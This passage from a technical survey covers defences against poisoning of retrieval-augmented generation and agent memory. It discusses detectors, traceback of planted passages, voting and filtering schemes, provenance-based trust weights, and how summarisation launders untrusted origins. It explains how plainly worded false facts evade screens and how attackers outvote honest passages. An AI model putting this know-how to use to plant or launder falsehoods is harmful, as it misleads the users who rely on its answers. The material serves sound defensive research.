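Still, a good screen stops most of these commands with modest drawbacks, at least when nobody has adapted the commands to evade it. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines five signals, including typical command phrases, contradictions within and between documents, and unusual formatting. The detector performed worse as the poison looked less like a command. It caught 100% of documents with an added command, 53% with an added contradiction, 20% with misleading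 qualifiers and none in which only a name or number had changed.

Each percentage comes from only about 15 poisoned documents, so the true rate for changed names and numbers could be as high as 20%. The retriever may also never have returned some of the missed documents. But the order of the four results makes sense, because changing a number doesn't affect a text's style.

Giri and colleagues also check whether the retrieved documents support the system's answer. Used alone, this check caught no poisoned documents, because a false document fully supports an answer copied from it.

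### False statements in an agent's memory

Karunanidhi then tested the Aegis screen on false facts using LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are buried in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, such as that the user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The exchanges contained no commands, and nobody refined them against the retriever or the screen. Karunanidhi submitted them as text from an untrusted source, such as a web page the agent had read.

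The screen rejected none of the 360 false memories. In an earlier run, it rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine memories because they contained strings that looked like passwords.

The agent answered 85.0% of the questions correctly before the attack and 30.0% afterwards, losing about two-thirds of the benefit of its memory. A false memory ranked first for every question, and 3 of the 15 memories that the agent read were false. Some of the new failures were refusals, because Karunanidhi had told the model to say when its memories didn't contain an answer. Aegis also ranks memories by where they came from, but at its default setting this made no measurable difference.

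The false memories made up only 1.2% of the total, but the attacker knew every question in advance and planted three memories for each, in a history of about 250 exchanges. An attacker who had to guess the questions would do less damage with the same number. On the other hand, the attacker did not try to improve on the first draft, and the result is more credible because it reflects badly on Karunanidhi's own product.

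### Whether text alone can reveal a falsehood

Karunanidhi argues that no better screen would have solved this, because the text alone doesn't determine whether a claim is false. The sentence "You have 15 Spotify playlists" is true of some users and false of others. A screen that reads only the sentence must treat both cases alike, so if it flags the sentence with probability q, its recall and false-alarm rate are both q.

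This can be made more general. For any screen that sees only the text,

Pr[flag | false] − Pr[flag | true] ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance between the wording of false statements and the wording of true ones. It is 0 if the two have exactly the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. No amount of engineering can get recall further above the false-alarm rate than d allows. Karunanidhi's claim is in effect that d is close to 0 for plainly worded falsehoods.

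The result of 0 out of 360 is weak evidence for that claim, because none of the four stages tries to judge whether a statement is true. The experiment shows that a screen for commands misses false facts, but a different kind of screen might catch them.

The value of d is not always close to 0, either. Zhang and colleagues' planted snippets were measurably more fluent than genuine ones, and Giri and colleagues caught half of the documents that contradicted themselves. But these differences come from how somebody wrote the text. A filter that relied on them would also flag true statements written in the same way, and the differences could disappear with a different author.

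A language model used as a filter can also draw on what it learned in training, so it can reject the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. The argument that filters miss poisoned documents therefore holds best for facts that no outsider could know, such as a user's playlists or a company's nightly hotel limit. People build private corpora and agent memories to store such facts.

### What outside evidence adds and costs

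A checker that can consult another source avoids this limit. In the hotel example, it could compare the wiki's figure with the official travel policy. Karunanidhi objects that a screen that already had the answer would make the memory unnecessary, but an agent could still use the wiki for everyday questions and look up the policy only before it pays. However, somebody has to decide in advance which source is authoritative, and many questions have no such source.

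A filter can compare the retrieved documents with each other without a trusted source, but this works only if the retriever also returns an unpoisoned document. Even then, a contradiction between two documents doesn't show which one is wrong. The figures for TRACE show that agreement between documents is no more reliable.

The agent can also cross-check what it reads by searching for independent evidence. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, this more than halved the attacker's success rate but made the agents less likely to recommend anything.

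Even a simple check of each source costs money. Zhang and colleagues calculated that asking a language model to judge every snippet a research agent retrieves would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls. Judging only snippets from user-generated pages would add 7% to 11%. They do not report how many planted snippets this check would catch. A real fact-check would also need further searches.

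Checking the finished report instead doesn't look promising. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with one that the same system wrote for the same question without the attack. With STORM, the average similarity was 0.889, compared with 0.796 for clean reports on different questions about the same topic. Two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer baseline. But an operator would rarely have a clean report to compare with, and one extra recommendation hardly changes a long report.

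### Why a low false-alarm rate can still be too high

Poisoned documents are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an attacker adds five texts to the 2,681,468 clean ones in the Natural Questions corpus, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments. An operator scans everything with a detector that catches all five and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags about 26,800 clean texts, so only one flag in about 5,400 is correct. In general, with N clean texts, n poisoned ones, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

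share of flags that are correct = r·n / (r·n + f·N)

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 540,000 clean texts. The detectors above all have much higher false alarm rates.

Screening only the texts that the retriever returns produces far fewer false alarms. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the retriever returns five texts for each, and the one question that the attacker targeted returns all five planted texts. The other 999 questions return 4,995 clean texts, of which the detector flags about 50. The operator then has about 50 false alarms for five correct flags, instead of the 26,800 false alarms from screening the whole corpus.

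The improvement occurs because the attacker makes poisoned documents far more common among the results for a targeted question than in the corpus as a whole.

This screening still has drawbacks. If each of five texts has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the screening removes at least one clean text for 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% of ordinary questions. It also has to run for every question, whereas an operator can scan the corpus once and then check only new documents. The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 1%, because clean texts that match a question well resemble planted ones more than a random text does.

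Some detectors judge all of a question's search results together. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, a detector with RevPRAG's 98% recall and 1% false-alarm rate raises about ten false alarms for every real attack. TRACE's balanced setting raises about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem themselves and recommend TRACE only as a first stage, with a slower check on whatever it flags.

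### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

An operator can also wait until somebody reports a wrong answer and then look for the document that caused it. This avoids most of the base-rate problem, because the search starts from one known failure and a few passages.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced a system of this kind, RAGForensics. It retrieves the texts that best match the reported question and uses a language model to identify which of them support the wrong answer. It removes those texts and retrieves again, until it flags none of the top results. The paper argues against searching the whole corpus because that would take too much computation and be too likely to flag harmless texts. Chen and colleagues later ran RAGForensics on PoisonedRAG attacks with three small models, and its recall was 85% to 99%.

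RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), also considers how each text affects the answer. According to *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), RAGOrigin goes down the search results in small batches, testing whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It then scores the texts on their similarity to the question and their influence on the answer, and sorts them into two groups.

Both systems point to whole chunks, which is a problem if somebody has changed one number in a long, useful wiki page. Cui and Liu's own method, RAGCharacter, tries to find the exact words. While the system runs normally, it logs every prompt and the position of each retrieved chunk. After a bad answer, it hides one chunk at a time and reruns the model to see which chunk the answer depends on. It does the same with sentences and phrases inside that chunk, then keeps halving the phrase to find the shortest span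 that affects the answer. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

Cui and Liu score the method with F1, which falls when the method misses planted text or marks innocent text. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over six models, the method scored 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. Cui and Liu also adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to mark exact words, and these versions scored 0.36 to 0.82 on Natural Questions with four of the models.

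Hiding text works less well if several documents support the same wrong answer. Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per question, and one alone was enough to produce the attacker's answer in all 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA and 91 of 92 on Natural Questions, so removing one passage may leave the answer unchanged. RAGCharacter can repeat its search up to three times, hiding more text each time.

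Tracing would also be harder to start in practice than in the experiments. Cui and Liu traced only answers that matched a wrong answer in the retrieved text. Newer models may give fewer such answers, since GPT-5-mini repeated the planted answer for only 3% to 10% of the attacked questions and declined to answer most of the others. Users would also report ordinary mistakes. Zou and colleagues' system got 30% of its Natural Questions items wrong without any attack, so an investigator who started from users' complaints would probably spend most of the time on errors that nobody had planted.

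## Answering correctly when some retrieved passages are poisoned

Detectors miss many poisoned documents, so some defences are designed to limit the effect on the answer when a few reach the model. Most of these defences compare the retrieved passages with each other, which works only while the clean passages outnumber the poisoned ones.

### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single poisoned passage can override the rest. RobustRAG, a defence from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps them apart:

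1. The retriever returns *k* passages, ten by default.
2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
3. The system ignores the "I don't know" replies and combines the other answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the system combines answers by majority vote. Free text is harder, because two answers can say the same thing in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

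μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of usable answers, and α and β are settings (0.2 and 3 for short answers). The model then answers the question again from these keywords, without seeing any passages. With ten usable answers, μ is 2, so one poisoned passage can't get a new word through by itself. With five or fewer, μ is at most 1, so it can.

A second version, which suits longer answers better, combines the passages one token at a time. The model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. No probability can exceed 1, so each poisoned passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token the model predicts without any passages.

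### A vote among five passages

Suppose the assistant retrieves five passages about the nightly hotel limit in Lisbon, which is €140. An attacker plants passages that give the limit as €180, and each one pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage out of the results. In the last column, the third-ranked honest passage is outdated and also gives €180.

| Poisoned passages | Honest passages left | Votes for €140 and €180, all honest pages correct | Votes for €140 and €180, one page out of date |
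| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 4 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
| Two | 3 | 3–2 | 2–3 |
| Three | 2 | 2–3 | 2–3 |

In general, let a be the number of honest votes for the right answer, b the number of honest votes for the most popular wrong answer, and k′ the number of poisoned passages. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the wrong answer, so the right answer is certain to win if

a − b > k′

If every honest passage gives the right answer, then a = k − k′ and b = 0, and the condition becomes k′ < k/2. Mistakes in honest passages lower the number of poisoned passages the vote can tolerate, which is why two are enough to defeat it in the last column.

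Only passages that answer the question count. Suppose the search returns two planted pages, two honest pages about expense claims, and the official travel policy. The attacker wins 2–1, although three of the five passages are honest. Xiang and colleagues therefore require useful honest passages to outnumber poisoned ones, but a company may have only one page that states the limit.

### What the certificate guarantees

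RobustRAG comes with a certificate, a proof that no attack within certain limits can spoil the answer to a particular question. For each test question, Xiang and colleagues calculate a number τ such that

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every r′ in R′

Here, a is the reference answer, R′ is the set of all responses the system could give with k′ poisoned passages, and M scores a response as 1 if it contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker may know everything about the system, write anything in the k′ passages and choose where they rank. A new attack within these limits can't invalidate the certificate, though it may well defeat a detector.

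The team tested 100 questions per dataset, each with ten passages, one of them poisoned. With Mistral-7B and the keyword version, they certified 38% of answers on RealtimeQA, a benchmark about current events, and 26% on Natural Questions. They certified 71% on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA. Without an attack, the keyword version answered 71% of the ordinary RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 69% for a system with no defence.

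Under the PoisonedRAG attack on RealtimeQA, the keyword version still answered 72% of questions correctly, and the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 15%. The certified 38% is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack, so the true worst case is between 38% and 72%. It could be below 72% because PoisonedRAG wasn't designed to beat this defence.

The certificate has limited use in a live system. Calculating τ requires the correct answer and the passages that the search would have returned without an attack, so an operator can't check whether the certificate covers a particular answer. The operator also has to assume a maximum number of poisoned passages. With five of the ten poisoned, certified accuracy was zero. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as an ordinary system.

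### Separating passages inside the model

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents SDAG, a method that keeps all the passages in one prompt but blocks attention between them. Normally, a model's attention mechanism lets each token draw on every earlier token, including those in other passages, so a poisoned passage can change how the model represents an honest one that follows it. With SDAG, the question and the answer can still draw on all the passages.

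With Llama-8B on Natural Questions and one of five passages poisoned, SDAG cut the attack's success rate from 41% to 17%. Accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%, because the model often gave a different wrong answer. With two of five passages poisoned, the success rate fell less, from 52% to 39%.

SDAG doesn't require retraining, but the operator must be able to change the model's attention, which rules out most models that companies rent. It also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, though brief extra training reversed the drop.

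### Discarding passages that disagree

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, describe a filter that removes outliers before the main model sees them. A separate model reads the question alone and then the question with each passage. If h₀ is its internal state after the question alone and hᵢ its state after the question with passage i, then

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

measures the effect of that passage. The filter subtracts the average effect, which mostly reflects the topic that the passages share. It then finds the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Outliers can't move this point arbitrarily far while they are in the minority. The filter discards passages far from this point or from their nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the original set.

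With one poisoned passage among ten, RAGSentinel kept the attack success rate at 11% or less across three attacks, three datasets and three models. Without a defence, the rates were 24% to 65%. Attackers who knew the method but had no access to the separate model succeeded only slightly more often.

Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every poisoned passage under certain conditions. The proof requires that most passages be unpoisoned, that the unpoisoned passages have similar effects on the separate model, and that the poisoned ones have clearly different effects. An operator can't verify these effects for a false claim that nobody has written yet.

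The paper argues that a false claim leaves a trace in the model's internal state that an attacker can't remove by rewording the claim. But the filter only measures how passages differ from each other, so if most of them contained the same false claim, it would probably discard the accurate one.

### When poisoned passages are in the majority

In the main PoisonedRAG experiments, almost everything the model read came from the attacker, which violated the honest-majority assumption. A vote would then confirm the false answer. RAGSentinel's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31% when five of ten passages were poisoned, and the attacker's answer was already more common than the right one with about four poisoned passages.

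Xiang and colleagues consider an honest majority realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. This is plausible for popular questions, but less so when few honest pages cover the subject, as with an invented brand. Each passage also gets a vote regardless of who wrote it, so an attacker who can post easily can get more votes.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, a defence that assumes planted passages resemble each other more than genuine ones do. For questions that one passage can answer, it sorts the results into two clusters and looks at the five most distinctive words. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it uses the size of the larger cluster to estimate how many passages are poisoned. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller one. It then removes that many passages, starting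 with those that appear most often among the most similar pairs.

RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 2% on Natural Questions with Google's Gemini, when poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones four to one. RobustRAG cut it only to 69%. RAGDefender needs no extra calls to a language model. It still worked fairly well when the attacker made the planted passages less alike, reducing that attack's success rate from 97% to 15% on MS-MARCO.

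However, Kim and colleagues used five genuine passages for each Natural Questions item, of which only one contained the answer and four were irrelevant. The genuine passages therefore had little in common, and the planted ones stood out. If several genuine pages repeated the correct limit, RAGDefender might remove those instead. Its clustering rule also always treats at least one passage as poisoned, so it discards genuine text even when a search returns no poisoned passages.

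RAGDefender is less effective against a single poisoned passage, which has no other poisoned passage to resemble. When Dekel and colleagues put one poisoned passage among five on Natural Questions, RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate only from 41% to 33%, and accuracy fell from 33% to 28%. With two among five, it cut the success rate from 52% to 19%, and combining it with SDAG lowered the rate to 16%.

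TrustRAG, which Huichi Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses clustering to filter out suspicious passages. The model then compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and tries to resolve any conflicts. This can help even when every retrieved passage is planted. When Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version under that condition on HotpotQA, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim fell from 77% to 9%. The model must have relied on what it learned in training or declined to commit to an answer. It could at best decline if asked about a company's hotel limit, which isn't in the training data.

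How well RAGPart, which Pathmanathan and colleagues presented alongside RAGMask, works depends on how much of each document is poisoned. RAGPart splits a document into *N* fragments, turns each into a vector, and averages the vectors of every group of *k* fragments. With *N* = 5 and *k* = 3, this gives ten versions of each document, each an averaged vector. The retriever searches each version separately, and the system keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

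Text inserted to attract the retriever should affect only some of these versions. Each of the ten versions contains three of the five fragments. Suppose a version is compromised only if at least two of its fragments are poisoned. With two poisoned fragments among the five, three versions are compromised and the seven clean ones outvote them. With three poisoned fragments, seven versions are compromised and the vote fails.

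On Natural Questions, the share of searches that returned a poisoned document fell from 10–91%, depending on the attack and the retriever, to at most 8%. But the share that returned at least one correct document also fell, from 78% to 54% with Contriever and from 55% to 18% with ANCE. Like RAGMask, RAGPart can't stop a false document that is already on the right subject.

### Questions that need several passages

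Suppose the employee asks whether a particular hotel in Lisbon is within the company's limit. One passage gives the hotel's price and another gives the limit, so neither answers the question alone. RobustRAG would get either "I don't know" or a guess from each passage.

Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise RobustRAG for assuming that each relevant passage is enough to answer the question by itself and that the retriever finds enough of them. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each. An operator can instead have the model read passages in small groups, but each poisoned passage then affects a whole group. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, so two poisoned passages could affect half of them. Passages that need to be combined may also end up in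 different groups.

Quan and colleagues compared several defences on both kinds of question. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. They measured accuracy without an attack and success rates with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten.

| Defence | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Attack success, Natural Questions | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Attack success, HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 38% | 76% | 51% |
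| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 55% | 23% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 9% | 71% | 19% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 61% | 6% |

RobustRAG lost 11 percentage points of accuracy on Natural Questions and 21 on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several articles. RAGSentinel lost 7 points on Natural Questions and 15 on HotpotQA. RAGSentinel may discard a passage that supplies a necessary fact just because the other passages discuss something else.

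The paper samples only 100 questions per dataset, so small differences mean little. RobustRAG even answered more HotpotQA questions correctly with a poisoned passage (64%) than without one (55%). But without an attack, it also scored 16 points below the undefended system on HotpotQA with each of the other two models, so that loss in accuracy is probably real.

SDAG may be better suited to these questions because the model can still combine facts from different passages when it writes the answer. With one poisoned passage among five, SDAG raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 15% to 23%.

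### What attack success rates leave out

A defence can change answers that the attack didn't affect. To measure this, Dahal and Xiong ran each question four times, with clean and poisoned search results, and with and without the defence. They then calculated four quantities:

- Prevention, P, is the share of all questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer when the results are poisoned.
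- Introduction, J, is the share on which the attacker's answer appears with the defence but not without it, again with poisoned results.
- Net reduction is N = P − J.
- Clean-target change, H, is how much the defence raises the share of answers containing the attacker's answer when the results are clean.

They tested TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage per question. By string matching, which counts any output that contains the attacker's answer, TrustRAG prevented 20 such outputs but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 and N was 0. Looking only at the original 60 would suggest that TrustRAG had stopped a third of the attacks. With clean results, the total rose from 17 to 29, so H was 12 percentage points.

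Dahal and Xiong then read the 40 outputs that had changed. They found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG tends to give long explanations (a median of about 170 words in a separate test on clean questions), which leave more room to mention an answer it doesn't accept.

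They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output endorsed the attacker's answer:

| Defence, HotpotQA with one poisoned passage | Contains the attacker's answer | Endorses the attacker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 35% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60% | 34% |
| TrustRAG | 60% | 11% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 72% | 61% |

TrustRAG stopped about two-thirds of the attacks when success was measured by whether the output endorsed the attacker's claim, but it appeared useless when success was measured by string matching. The judge was uncertain about roughly a tenth of the outputs both with and without TrustRAG, too few to explain the whole drop in successful attacks. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 outputs for which it gave a definite verdict.

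RobustRAG did much worse in Dahal and Xiong's tests than in its own paper. They adapted the method, retrieved five passages instead of ten, and used questions that often need several passages. On Natural Questions, it still cut endorsement from 42% to 20%.

Telling Llama-3-8B to be cautious about unreliable evidence backfired, raising endorsement from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong don't explain why. In the experiments by Bi and colleagues, a warning made research agents harder to fool, perhaps because those agents could look for more evidence, while Llama-3-8B had only the five passages. The result comes from one prompt and one small model, so it doesn't establish how often warnings do harm.

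A paper that reports success rates with and without a defence already gives N, but readers can't tell from N alone how many new failures the defence caused. Few papers report how often the attacker's answer appears when nothing is poisoned.

String matching is also less reliable for defended systems. Zou and colleagues found only a small gap between string matching and manual checks, but their system had no defence. A defence that makes the model discuss conflicting evidence can widen that gap considerably. Kim and colleagues relied on string matching. Dekel and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, and SDAG still performed better.

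The way researchers save outputs can change their results. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of each RobustRAG answer. With five poisoned passages per question, the attacker's answer therefore seemed to appear in only 26% of HotpotQA outputs, when the true figure was 91%.

A low attack success rate also doesn't mean the answers are right, since a system that refuses every question would score zero. Dahal and Xiong tried to check TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean HotpotQA questions, but the judge couldn't grade 147 of the answers as correct or incorrect. Their test therefore leaves unclear how much accuracy TrustRAG loses on ordinary questions, though Quan and colleagues found little loss with a different version of the setup.

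## Ranking documents by where they came from

A vote among passages gives a contractor's wiki page as much weight as the finance team's travel policy. An operator who knows where each document came from can instead rank those from trusted sources higher, without having to judge whether their contents are true. Documents from those sources are then more likely to reach the model.

### Labels that record origin

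A provenance label records where a text came from and through which channel it arrived. The system should assign the label when the text enters the corpus, because the text alone may not reveal its origin later. Aegis, Karunanidhi's memory store, gives the user's own messages a trusted label and marks web pages, tool output and text from other agents "untrusted". A program that writes to the store can claim a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one.

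An attacker can't improve a label based on a document's source by rewording the text. Judging reliability from the text itself is easy to exploit. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, had a language model rate statements by how confident they sounded. False statements in an authoritative tone scored 0.96 out of 1 on average, and hedged ones scored 0.25. Singh wrote the authoritative statements to sound reliable, but an attacker would do the same.

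The label records where information came from, whether or not it is true. For example, a web page may give the right hotel limit when a user misremembers it. Karunanidhi points out that this lets a system assign labels without knowing any of the facts, but also keeps labels from being a complete defence.

A label's reliability also depends on what the system knows about the channel. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) assumes that the system verifies each channel, for example by requiring signed responses from tools. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, everything the tool returns still gets a trusted label.

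### A trust term in the ranking score

*TriShieldRAG* gives exact weights for combining provenance with other signals. After the retriever returns its best *k* documents, the system scores each document d:

trust(d) = 0.45 · prov(d) + 0.35 · c(d) + 0.20 · rel(d)

The provenance value prov(d) comes from a list of sources. It is 1 for curated sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for those marked as poisoned. The consistency score c(d) measures how many of the document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents, and rel(d) is the retriever's relevance score. The system drops every document that scores below 0.35 and sorts the rest. Relevance has the smallest weight because attackers try hardest to raise it.

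A document from a curated source scores at least 0.45 even if c(d) and rel(d) are both 0, so the system never drops it. The paper notes that this guarantee fails if an attacker can fake the label. An attacker who can edit a page inside a curated source doesn't need to fake the label, because the system won't drop the edited page either.

The table applies the formula to the hotel example. The relevance scores are the similarities from the earlier example, and the consistency scores are made up.

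| Document | prov | c | rel | trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel policy with the correct limit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Wiki page with a false limit, wiki listed as curated | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| The same page, wiki not on the list | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| The same page, source marked as poisoned | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

If the company lists its wiki as curated, the contractor's false page ranks above the official policy. Taking the wiki off the list puts the policy first, but the false page stays in the results. It stays even if the operator has marked its source as poisoned, because its score of 0.39 is still above the threshold.

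The consistency term can help the attacker, because planted documents that push the same claim share many words. *TriShieldRAG* measured what share of the documents must be poisoned before the poisoned ones score higher on consistency than the clean ones. The expected share was 50%, but the measured share was 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. Two planted documents out of five are therefore enough on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

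When four of the five documents were poisoned, a poisoned document ranked first for 32% of the Natural Questions items and 63% of the HotpotQA items, even though the experimenters had marked every planted document as poisoned. Marking them gave clean documents from unknown sources an advantage of 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18. The paper calls this set-up unrealistic because an operator who could mark the planted documents would already have solved the problem.

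### Choosing the weight

Karunanidhi's experiments show how much depends on the size of the trust term. They use the 120 questions and 360 false memories from the screening test described earlier. Aegis scores a memory m for a query q as

score(m) = wₛ · sim(q, m) + wₜ · t(m) + smaller terms

where t(m) is 0 for untrusted text and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks a conversation only when its advantage in similarity is greater than

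0.7 · wₜ / wₛ

Aegis's default weights, wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, give a margin of 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, and their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence, well above the margin. Accuracy was 31.7% with the default trust term and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Karunanidhi chose the weight by intuition and says this short calculation would have revealed the problem.

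Karunanidhi then raised wₜ to 0.35 and lowered wₛ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%. But the false memories were the only untrusted text in that corpus, so the label identified the poison perfectly. To see what happens when the label is less reliable, Karunanidhi built two more corpora, M and N.

| Corpus | Which text is untrusted | Accuracy without the trust term | Accuracy with the larger weight |
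| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | false memories only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| M | false memories and much more harmless text | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| N | the genuine memories that contain the answers | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The trust term helped a great deal in corpus M, even though about 94% of the untrusted text was harmless. None of that harmless text contained an answer, so pushing it out of the results removed distractions without losing any answers. Karunanidhi therefore treats 70.0% as an upper limit on the benefit.

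Corpus N contained no poisoned documents, but with the larger weight, the search returned none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. In about 96% of its answers, the agent said that it didn't know.

The collapse occurs because the larger weight lowers an untrusted memory's score by 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points, while even a perfect match adds only 0.45 points for similarity. To outrank a trusted memory with a similarity of 0.5, an untrusted one would need a similarity above 1.04, but the maximum is 1. A customer's email that answers the question exactly would therefore rank below a vaguely related remark by the user.

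An attacker can also exploit this to make genuine information impossible to find, by ensuring that it enters the memory only through an untrusted channel. An overcautious operator can accidentally hide information in the same way. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so if 10% of a company's answers are in untrusted text, the agent would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise have answered.

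The larger weight also failed to remove all the false memories, which still made up 8.8% of what the agent read in the original corpus, down from 20%. The agent read 15 memories per question, and the lowest-ranked trusted ones probably matched the question so weakly that a false memory worded to match it could still outrank them. The penalty therefore most affects honest text that nobody has worded to match a question.

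Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because an attacker can raise a false memory's similarity score by about as much as the scores of honest memories differ. This is plausible, but the experiments tried only two weights with one embedding model. A margin slightly above 0.32 would have kept these false memories from outranking the evidence, with a smaller penalty on honest text. Nobody has tested such a margin, and a more careful attacker could probably raise similarity by more than 0.32.

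### A cap on untrusted items

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the penalty with a cap on the number of untrusted memories the agent reads. An attacker couldn't exceed the cap, however closely the planted text matched the question. The agent could still read untrusted evidence up to the cap, even when many trusted memories were loosely relevant. A score penalty can't guarantee both. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested the idea.

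The effect of a cap would depend heavily on its size. In that experiment, the false memories took 3 of the 15 places when there was no defence, so a cap of three would have changed nothing, while a cap of one would have removed two of them. But legitimate untrusted text competes with planted text for the same few places, and the planted text may match the question better. A cap therefore helps most when trusted evidence exists and least when the answer is only in an untrusted source.

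*MAP-Graph* (2026), a memory system for groups of agents, first removes every record that the agent has no permission to read, so a close match can't make up for missing permission. It then ranks the remaining records by multiplying similarity by trust instead of adding the two. This moves less trusted records down without discarding them.

Multiplying reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a false memory has a similarity of 0.9 and the genuine evidence has 0.58. The system has to multiply untrusted scores by less than about 0.64 to rank the false memory below the evidence. If the genuine evidence also came from an untrusted source, its score would fall to about 0.37, and any trusted memory with a higher similarity would outrank it.

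MAP-Graph calculates trust from a record's ancestry, the earlier records an agent used to write it. A harmless-looking note can therefore get a low score because of the web page it was based on. Tracking ancestry matters most for agents that write their own memories.

### How a memory loses its origin

An agent that reads a web page may save only a short summary in its own words. In a later session, the agent finds the summary among its memories and may treat it as something it already knew. This can happen weeks later, as O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*

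Laundering is the loss of an untrusted origin along the way. Louck describes three routes, which could each affect the hotel limit:

- Self-summarisation: the agent reads the false limit on a web page and saves it as a note of its own. The note no longer mentions the page.
- Trusted-tool echo: a tool that the company trusts, such as its internal search, returns text from the page. The system labels the result as coming from the tool.
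- Manufactured corroboration: the attacker plants the false limit in several places, and the agent takes their agreement as confirmation.

Louck also proves, for a simplified model of memory, that checking a memory's content or derivation history isn't enough to stop laundering.

When an agent summarises what it has read, it can lose the record of where the text came from, even without a clever attacker. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had six small open models turn what an agent had seen into memories, without asking them to keep track of sources. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, the models rewrote outside text as the user's own history or an established procedure 95.8% to 100% of the time. The attack still failed in some cases because the agent ignored the memory. Stronger models told to record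 sources may do better.

Rewriting can also remove the signs a detector looks for. In the team's synthetic cases, 93.3% of attacks succeeded with no defence, and the same share succeeded with a prompt-injection filter.

Agents without a memory feature can also have this problem. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that coding agents summarise long sessions to save space, and that these summaries also mix trusted and untrusted text.

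To prevent laundering, a system has to pass labels on when it writes something new. Xu and colleagues propose that a summary may keep information from its sources but may not gain authority. For each claim q in a summary,

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority of any source that supports q

unless the platform has recorded a specific approval from the user. Suppose a summary combines the user's preference for central hotels with a nightly limit from a web page. The preference keeps the user's authority, but the limit gets only the web page's. A phrase such as "confirmed by the user" in the text makes no difference, because the system reads authority from its own records.

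### Tracking origin through each step

Singh measured what such tracking could achieve, using a memory that stores a probability for every possible value of each attribute, such as which database a project uses. Each new statement changes these probabilities by an amount that depends on its reliability r, which Singh sets to the lower of two numbers, one for the source and one for the wording. Confident wording therefore cannot raise a statement's reliability above the limit for its source.

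If there are only two possible values, V and W, each statement in favour of W changes the odds by a fixed factor:

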